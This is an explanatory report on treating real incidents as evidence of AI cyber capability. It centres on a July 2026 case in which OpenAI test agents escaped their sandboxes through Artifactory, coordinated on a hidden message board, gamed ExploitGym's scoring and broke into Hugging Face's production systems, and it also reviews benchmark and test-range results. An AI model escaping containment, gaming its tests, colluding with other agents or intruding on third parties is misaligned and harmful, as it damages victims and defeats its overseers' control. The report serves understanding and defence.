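# Real-world incidents as evidence of what AI models can do

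## What does it mean to use an incident as evidence of what a model can do?

People who defend computer networks want to know what AI models can do to those networks. Most of their evidence comes from test results that developers and outside evaluators publish as new models appear. Occasionally a model breaks into a real system, which is also evidence. In July 2026, for example, models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the production systems (the ones that serve real users) of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

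OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. In *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) said it was publishing preliminary findings partly to help defenders understand what had happened and partly "to help calibrate on what models are now capable of". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-stage attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI wrote that the incident implies these "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings".

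These two statements require different evidence. Calibrating means correcting an estimate, so defenders would need to learn roughly how much more to expect of models than they did before. The claim that an ability seen in simulation carries over to real systems is smaller, and one real case is strong evidence for it.

### Three versions of the argument

The weak version of the argument is that an incident proves something is possible. If a model has carried out an intrusion, models can carry out intrusions. The security company Sophos wrote that the Hugging Face case "closes one debate. AI can hack." One case is enough to prove this, provided the account is right about what the model did and what people did. If a person had picked the target and done the hard parts, the case would prove less about what the model can do.

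How much anyone learns from such a proof depends on what they believed before. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) the day after the disclosure. It argued that expert assessments and several benchmarks had already given reason to expect this of leading models with their safeguards disabled. Someone who had read those results therefore had little to learn from the incident, but a company board that had never heard of them might have had a good deal to learn.

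The middle version is the claim that defenders learn more from an incident than from a score. It can fail even where the weak version holds. A score covers only part of a risk assessment, which *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) divides into the usual three steps of identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and working out the consequences. A benchmark's designers identify a hazard when they choose an ability to test, and running the test helps them estimate frequency, but practical constraints may still keep attackers from using the ability much. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, adds that a score measures performance under fixed conditions but doesn't reflect the containment around the model. By contrast, a real intrusion involves a real target, real defenders and real consequences, even if for only one victim.

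Epoch AI's argument also counts against the middle version. If the scores supported the right forecast, they did so before the break-in, when a defender could still have used the warning. OpenAI uses the incident to confirm a test result, which requires having a test result first, so its wording does not settle the matter.

The strong version of the claim is that an incident measures how capable models are now. Measurement requires a scale and a count of attempts, and Siddik finds that neither OpenAI's account nor a similar one from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, establishes how often such events recur. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) cautions that its cases were isolated events, not part of a controlled comparison. Benchmark scores have a milder form of this problem. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning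 conference ICML, argues that a benchmark result is itself an inference that rests on a theory of what it means to be capable at a task.

The sections below test all three versions.

### Capability, propensity and the other terms

A model's *capability* is what it can do when somebody sets it up to do its best. Its *propensity* is how often it does something it can do, under given conditions. For example, a model that writes a working attack program on request has the capability to write one. Its propensity to write one unasked when stuck on another task is how often it does so in that situation.

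The two behave differently enough to need different mathematics. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model in the theory of testing, in which the chance of success on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the capability of the system, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is the steepness of the change from failure to success. The chance of success rises with θ and is 50% when θ equals b. With a = 1, a system two units above the difficulty succeeds about 88% of the time, and one two units below succeeds about 12% of the time.

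With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the system's position on a scale such as risk aversion, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range in which it does well, and A scales the peak to 1. One example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). A system that is too risk-averse can choose the $10, and one that is too risk-seeking can choose the 1% chance of $500, even if both are able to calculate the averages. Across six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

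In terms of the first formula, an intrusion is a success on a task whose difficulty, b, nobody has measured. The success makes it unlikely that the model's ability, θ, is far below b. But without a value for b, we can't place the model on a scale, which is a serious obstacle for the strong version.

An intrusion that nobody ordered also depends on propensity, since the model had to choose to intrude as well as be able to. Epoch AI separates the two, treating the models' choice to attack as very important and their ability to do so as unsurprising. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI's test launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Dividing 700 by the total would give a poor estimate of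 propensity, because the runs used several models and an agent that never came across the board had no occasion to join in.

Putting models in the same situation repeatedly is a cleaner way to study propensity. Anthropic later ran two newer models through a simulated copy of one of its own incidents. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model had, but still at rates Anthropic called concerning. They took those actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is wary of applying the result to real systems.

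In these accounts, an *agent* is a model given tools and left to take many steps towards a goal by itself. When someone asks a chatbot why a program crashes, it answers once. If the same model has the program's files and a way to run them, it can change a line, run the program, read the error and try again for hours.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. OpenAI's models were working on one called ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent is given an input that triggers a software flaw and must build a working attack from it. *ExploitGym* (2026) reports that the best combination of model and agent software solved 157 tasks within a two-hour limit, with standard defences switched off.

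A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks, where the attacker has to get from one stage to the next instead of solving separate puzzles. The UK AI Security Institute has one that imitates a company's network. Builders deliberately make ranges realistic, and Anthropic mentions that, as a side effect, a model can't clearly tell that it has left the exercise just because a target looks real.

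Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of document. In a *capability report*, a developer or evaluator states what a model can do. For example, Anthropic's system card for its model Mythos 5 includes results on two benchmarks for finding new software flaws. An *incident report* is an account of a real security event by the victim, the operator of the system or an investigator. In July, the software developer Simon Willison gathered the three sources then available on the Hugging Face case: the paper on the benchmark, the victim's report and OpenAI's report. METR's investigation and a longer account from OpenAI followed in late August.

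A key question in many incident reports is whether the attacker used a *zero-day*, a software flaw unknown to the maker when somebody first exploits it. Finding one is better evidence of skill than reusing a known weakness, because there is no published description to copy. OpenAI's models found a zero-day in Artifactory, a program that supplied software packages to the test machines, and used it to reach the internet. Anthropic's models got into real systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. Both companies had a model in somebody else's network, but OpenAI's incident is stronger evidence of skill.

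### Why developers test with safeguards reduced

*Safeguards* are the refusal training, filters and monitors that limit what a deployed model will do. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that when staff investigating the break-in sent records of the attack to commercial models for analysis, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines.

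Safeguards make capability tests harder to interpret, because a model that refuses a task scores zero, as does a model that tries and fails. With the safeguards on, a developer would learn little from a low score about what people could do with the released model if the safeguards failed. OpenAI therefore estimates what it calls maximal cyber capabilities by running the evaluation without its production classifiers, the programs that stop a deployed model from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the purpose is to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need before deployment.

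Safeguards can be "reduced" in different ways. Anthropic's models ran without classifiers or the usual misuse monitoring but kept their safety training. For some other tests, the company uses "helpful-only" versions, which also lack that training. OpenAI says its models ran without classifiers and were also less likely to refuse cyber tasks. Anthropic says testing this way is safe only if the containment holds.

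An intrusion during a test is therefore evidence of what a model can do without its usual safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its test models did. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* similarly describes the OpenAI case as a sign of what models can do, particularly once developers remove the restrictions. Defenders should discount this evidence heavily when considering an attacker with an ordinary subscription to a commercial model, but much less when considering one who has downloaded a model and stripped out its safeguards. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

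### Three sorts of incident

In misuse by human attackers, a person has a model do part of the work of an attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes earlier such attacks, in which AI wrote code or phishing emails or automated single tasks. The person and the model produce the result together, so it can be hard to tell how much the model contributed. If the attacker used a commercial model, the case is also evidence about its safeguards, which the attacker had to get past.

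Models also exceed their bounds during tests, without anyone directing them at the victim. Besides the OpenAI case, there are three incidents that Anthropic found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Six of those runs reached the real systems of three organisations, although the prompt told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) cites a security incident report from the UK AI Security Institute and a Reuters story, based on reporting by The Information, about a Meta model that hacked another company during testing. METR has a longer list of 44 incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but the list includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions as well as those that broke out of a test.

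Incidents that happen during testing have the best records, since the developer knows which model ran, may hold the transcripts and can count the runs that went as planned. They are less direct evidence of what attackers will do. Sophos describes the Hugging Face break-in as more about containment than about attackers, because nobody had set out to hack that company.

When an unknown operator uses AI in an attack, investigators have much less evidence to work with. The security company Sysdig has described an extortion campaign by an operator it named JADEPUFFER, and assesses the campaign as the first documented case of ransomware that a language model ran from end to end. In a case like this, investigators mostly have the traces left on the victim's systems. They have to infer which model left them, what a person contributed and how many earlier attempts failed.

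When Hugging Face published its report on the intrusion on 16 July, it could tell that an autonomous agent had done the work but did not know which model was behind it. It thought the agent was using either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an open model without restrictions. Either would have meant that an outsider already had this capability and was using it. Five days later, it emerged that the models were OpenAI's own, including an unreleased research prototype, and had been running with reduced safeguards in OpenAI's test programme.

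## What happened in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026?

The intrusion began with a routine test in early July, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it did not intend to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it away from the internet and the other agents. But all the agents got their software packages through one internal copy of Artifactory, which they came to use to communicate with each other and to get out of their sandboxes.

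The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August has the fullest chronology and ends with a table of dated events. All times here are in UTC.

### Warning signs from April to early July

OpenAI's agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring. The earliest case in the company's table is a file that an agent wrote there on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that required online documents it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a file behind by accident. Four days later, another agent couldn't find a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and wrote their own, and the notes grew into a message board.

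On 26 May, agents got onto the internet through Artifactory for the first time. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

Some of this early activity involved Hugging Face. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file used a Hugging Face user's access token (a kind of password) already exposed online. On 26 May, agents found six more exposed tokens, created a repository on the site and set up a small application there to relay web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July intrusion.

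Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that agents had compromised two Hugging Face user accounts in May and mapped parts of the platform's network. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company had privately notified Hugging Face after reviewing the findings. But getting into a user's account is much less serious than getting into the company's own systems, and Cross reports no direct evidence linking the May activity to the July intrusion.

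Other companies' services were involved too. Staff at a startup called Parse learned in September that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. They describe this in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation they wrote with several outside researchers.

The most serious warning came on 26 June, when agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents kept their access for another week, until the traffic they generated brought Artifactory down late on 4 July.

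OpenAI then took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt copy. On 6 July it reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory, and on 7 July it resumed its cyber tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, though responders had identified it on 27 June. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to act sooner.

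This history affects what the July events show about capability. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) dates the start of the research model's training to 11 June, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The message board and the route to the internet were both open by then. OpenAI also found that probing of infrastructure outside the assigned task became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the model.

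So the model that led the intrusion had in effect practised on the service it later escaped through, although the flaw it used in July was new. The escape is therefore probably weaker evidence of what the model could do against an unfamiliar system. The entry into Hugging Face's production systems is better evidence of that.

### From the sandbox to the internet, 7 to 10 July

Many of the agents launched after 7 July had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, across many attempts. Those tasks are 22% of the benchmark but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR likewise found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task.

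Just after midnight on 8 July, an agent used the rebuilt Artifactory to reach a public website, the bug tracker of an open-source project. Later that day, agents found a new way to leave each other messages. Within a few hours of the first message on what became the main board, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages.

On 9 July, two agents independently gained root access (full control) to the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. The second agent then tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent got around them through Artifactory.

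Agents also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. This gave them a machine outside OpenAI's network, from which they ran much of the later attack. They did not break into Modal's own platform.

METR estimates that, from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began, most of the agents' activity on the board went into fooling ExploitGym's automatic scoring. One agent acted as a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

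The agents had by then inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to the test. OpenAI and METR differ on whether the agents mainly wanted the solutions or information about the scoring. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

### Inside Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July. An agent obtained confidential information, including credentials for the production environment, from a worker, a process that handles the datasets users upload. It had not yet run any commands on the worker. Less than half an hour later, the credentials were on the message board. After a second agent reproduced the result, according to METR, hundreds of agents left their other projects to work on getting further into the systems.

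At 16:07 that day, an agent ran its own command on a Hugging Face worker for the first time. By the evening, the agents could keep sending commands to the workers they controlled and were taking control of more. One agent later got root access to a production node, one of the machines that run the workers.

Around midnight, an agent used a stolen credential to get what OpenAI calls administrator-equivalent access to a cluster, a group of machines managed as one system. Early on 12 July, agents started their own programs in two other connected clusters, with access to the underlying machine in one of them. According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one worker to having administrative and machine-level access across several clusters.

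They spent much of 12 July collecting credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, code repositories, internal messaging and private network. They also downloaded a 731-megabyte private file belonging to CyberGym, a related benchmark. In the first hour of 13 July, they downloaded the company's source code. Later, they changed a private code repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change, but the change never reached production.

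The last action that Hugging Face recovered is from 14:14 on 13 July, the day it cut off the agents' access. Activity had already fallen considerably on 12 July. METR found that a large fraction of the agents' runs, including those of every central coordinator it had identified, ended at the same time around the start of that day. METR does not know why, so the fall may have had little to do with Hugging Face's defences.

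### What the agents reached and what they did not

According to OpenAI, agents ultimately ran code on 41 production workers, gained root access to at least one production node and administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster, obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

"Administrator-equivalent" may overstate the agents' access. In the detailed account of that night, OpenAI describes the access as read-only and for taking inventory, so the agents could see what was in that cluster but not necessarily change it. They did make changes in the two clusters where they started their own programs.

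The intrusion affected customers much less than it affected the company. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary at length. The only customer content accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records read were operational data tied to search queries. The intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, packages or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). Hugging Face had already said in its first notice that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and had checked that its published software was clean.

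Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that the absence of unauthorised packages does not mean that nobody had the access needed to alter a package. The agents, for example, could write to the company's code and changed a private repository, but nothing they wrote reached users.

The agents also read some of the company's internal conversations. Swarm traces documents them searching Hugging Face's Slack for information about their evaluation. But Adrien Carreira, an engineer who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved with some caution.

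In an update on 28 July, OpenAI reported that the models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face as part of the incident. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

On 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, agents in the test programme also gained control of a cluster in OpenAI's own research environment and read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model and got in using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI treats this breach as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and says the incident as a whole had no effect on its customers' data or its products.

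### The scale of the attack

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 attacker actions and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters of related actions. The total is from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a blog post by the company noze, breaks the total down by day.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
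| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up an outside base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading to its clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

About 44% of the 17,613 actions took place on 11 July. Another 28% took place in the first two days, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems, so the total includes actions outside the company.

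The figure is also likely to be an undercount, because Hugging Face rebuilt the sequence from logs retrieved from the agents' outside base and counted only the actions it could recover. Its first notice mentioned "tens of thousands of automated actions".

Only OpenAI's records could show how many agents were involved. Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent" throughout, as if there had been one attacker. METR's figures of about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack come from OpenAI's records, which also show more than 70,000 messages and files sent on the main board between 8 and 13 July.

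When the attack started, 533 agents were already active on the board and in a position to join. Over 90% of them soon did. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but took part because they thought it would help the group.

The agents also left a large amount of public evidence. They had used link-shortening services to store pieces of their programs, and in September Swarm traces reassembled more than 80,000 of these programs from links that were still online. Hugging Face confirmed that the programs matched its own findings. It had known that the agents used such services but had not known about this set of links.

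### How the incident became known

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it ended, but could not say who was responsible. The company had reported it to law enforcement and was still working out whether it had affected customers or partners. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in Artifactory. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs that evening. The attack on OpenAI's own systems had set off the alert, and nothing yet pointed to Hugging Face.

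On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face learned that they had been investigating the same attack. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them in response to a break-in on its own systems. It had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

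OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, writing that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity on 19 July, but Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion into its own systems, and published a notice about it, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which sets out how the attackers got in and moved through the network, and how the company investigated. The next day, OpenAI named Artifactory as the software its models had escaped through. Willison noted at the time that the release notes for a new version of Artifactory listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI.

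OpenAI made the events of May and June public in its Black Hat talk on 5 August. On 26 August, it released its technical report, and METR published its independent investigation, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR focused on 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warning signs comes mainly from OpenAI's disclosures.

On 3 August, the security expert Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped from the lab. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

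## What do benchmarks and company reports show, and where do they fall short?

Defenders could already read a good deal about what AI models could do before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on the ExploitGym benchmark. The first ExploitGym results came out in May 2026, two months before the intrusion. In April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had published new results from its simulated networks, and Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not willing to release to the public.

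### How ExploitGym scores an attack

The tasks come from real flaws in widely used software, with 520 tasks from 161 ordinary programs and code libraries, 185 from the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. An agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and the input that triggers it. It then has to run its own code on the target with privileges it should not have. As proof, it fetches a secret string, called a flag, that it cannot reach legitimately.

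An attack scores only if it gets the flag by using the flaw in the task rather than a different one. A separate AI agent judges this by reading the record of the run. The researchers checked two such judges against human experts on 58 runs. One agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

This second condition makes a large difference. So do the standard defences, which the researchers switched off for the main test and later switched back on for the tasks each model had solved. The table gives the counts from *ExploitGym*, each out of 898 tasks.

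| Model | Got the flag | Used the intended flaw (the official score) | Still succeeded with defences on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

GPT-5.5's result is therefore 210, 120 or 21, depending on the question. The official score of 120 is the right one for a company deciding how urgently to fix a particular flaw. But attackers don't care which flaw they use, so 210 is a better guide to the threat. However, most real systems have the standard defences on, which stopped more than four-fifths of GPT-5.5's successful attacks, leaving 21.

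The scores also depend on how long the agents had. Each got one two-hour attempt per task, and GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of them. When the researchers allowed six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks near the end, while the older Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour. Together, the models solved 239 tasks, including those solved in the longer runs. OpenAI later counted 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, which implies that models have solved the other 700 at least once. Newer models and many more attempts both contributed to that rise, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

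The researchers don't have a working attack for every one of the 198 tasks, and they accept that some of the flaws may not be exploitable. A model's failure on one of those flaws isn't evidence about its ability.

A low score can also reflect unwillingness. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, even though OpenAI had switched off its filters for the test. Opus 4.7 scored lower than its predecessor, and the records show that it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. The score therefore reflects propensity as well as capability. When the researchers ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal filters on, the filters blocked 88% of the runs before the agent had used any tools, and the rest made no progress towards an attack.

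### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

ExploitGym tests one skill at a time, while AISI's cyber ranges test many in sequence. The best-known range is "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step hacking test. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Step counts separate a model that nearly succeeds from one that fails at once, but they don't explain why a model gets stuck. AISI notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a model can stall because it lacks a hacking skill or because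 it loses track of a long plan.

In a later round, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also became the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems. TechInformed reports the count for Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer has since released its weights. The table shows these alongside the results from Zero Energy, AISI's newest range.

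| Range | Model | Completed runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
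| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is an easy target by real-world standards. The model starts with access to the network, and the builders put in weaknesses for it to find. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

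AISI's Zero Energy test range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Most importantly, AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

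The five hours in that headline are from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models also formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do on its earlier ranges.

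The test conditions limit what the result shows. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The range's machines had automated protection, but no security team was monitoring for attacks or responding to them. AISI had also turned off one set of Windows protections because it worked badly in a simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI considers their starting point roughly equivalent to that of an attacker who already has a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

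The result is therefore strong evidence that these models can move through a hardened network once they have a foothold, but much weaker evidence that they can gain that foothold. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version of the range.

The lack of a security team may be the test's most important limitation. In a median run, GPT-6.2 Astra was active on the network for more than 15 hours, and a good team might have noticed it in that time. The test can't show whether a team would have done so, or whether the model would have worked more quietly if it had a reason to.

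Some of the simplifications made the task harder, though. The models had no internet access, and the small network had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems of the kind most companies have, all of which can give an attacker a way in. AISI describes the result as a floor on the models' abilities and thinks better software around the models, a larger budget or a human guide could improve on it.

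### Why did GPT-5.6 Sol fail the range after taking part in a real intrusion?

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, yet it was one of the models involved in breaking into Hugging Face. Both results can be accurate because the two attacks were very different.

In July, Sol had help from the research model that led the intrusion and from other agents' posts on the message board, so the intrusion doesn't show that Sol could have done the same on its own.

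The number of agents matters even if they share nothing with each other. Suppose a single attempt has a 1% chance of success. AISI made 12 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra. In 12 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%. In 700, roughly the number of agents in the attack, it is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%. The 1% is made up and the real attempts were far from independent, but the example shows how a model can fail every time in a small test and still be dangerous in large numbers.

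The agents in July could also use the internet, including the credentials and the application that people had left exposed there. A sealed range with no real users contains such mistakes only if its builders put them there.

Sol has also been tested on FrontierCyber, a suite of challenges on real software and hardware run by the security company Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol succeeded on 14% of the challenges in the easy tier and 17% of those in the hard tier, compared with 63% and 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any in the top tier. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes how the consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by what they did on a test network. Sol came third with a score of 46, but only Claude Mythos, which scored 80, broke in without a stolen credential. These results are consistent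 with Sol sometimes succeeding against real software and often failing against a closed network.

A score of zero on the hardest range should give defenders little reassurance. Few companies have a network as carefully secured as Zero Energy, and AISI notes that Sol might have solved it with more time, a larger budget or different prompting. AISI published the result in December, so it could not have falsely reassured anyone in July, but the next model's failure could mislead someone in the same way.

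### What could outsiders check in the Mythos Preview report?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, calls the model the company's most capable so far and describes "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. The company also said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

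The leap in Mythos Preview's ability was fairly easy to check, because outsiders could test the model if Anthropic gave them access. AISI found that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, a level at which no model had solved anything before April 2025, and that it was the first model to finish The Last Ones. ExploitGym also ranked it first, but that check was less independent. The researchers obtained the Mythos Preview results together with Anthropic and judged them using only Anthropic's own software, whereas two judges scored most of the other models. This probably had little effect, since the two judges agreed on 94% of the 313 runs that both scored.

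The thousands of flaws were much harder to check. Publishing the details of a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers, so Anthropic had good reason to hold most of them back. Critics objected that the most alarming claim therefore depended mainly on the company's word. AISI's tests didn't settle the matter, since they used simulated networks with known weaknesses. ExploitGym offers some indirect support. Mythos Preview used a flaw other than the one in the task in 69 of its 226 successful attacks, and in some cases models looked for new flaws unprompted. But a model that can find another flaw in an old version of a program may be unable to find thousands in current software.

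In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi defends Anthropic against the natural comparison with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019 as potentially dangerous and that turned out to be harmless. He argues that OpenAI did not know what GPT-2 could do and was being cautious in general, while Anthropic was responding to the specific danger that anyone with a credit card could have used its model to attack almost any software.

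That is a real difference between the two cases, but it depends on the claim about the flaws being true, which the critics wanted to see demonstrated. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model, which suggests that the company believed its own report but doesn't show that the report was right.

Readers may have no way to catch even small errors in such a document. The day after publication, Anthropic removed a quotation from the card because it had come from Claude Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview. The error had nothing to do with hacking, but nobody without Anthropic's records could have spotted it.

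A capability report can also go out of date while the model keeps its name. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as the April version had, and AISI says that large jumps in capability don't always come with a new release.

### Cheating and broken tasks

A test score is supposed to reflect the skill being tested. If a model gets the answer some other way, the score can be far too high, and correcting for this is surprisingly hard.

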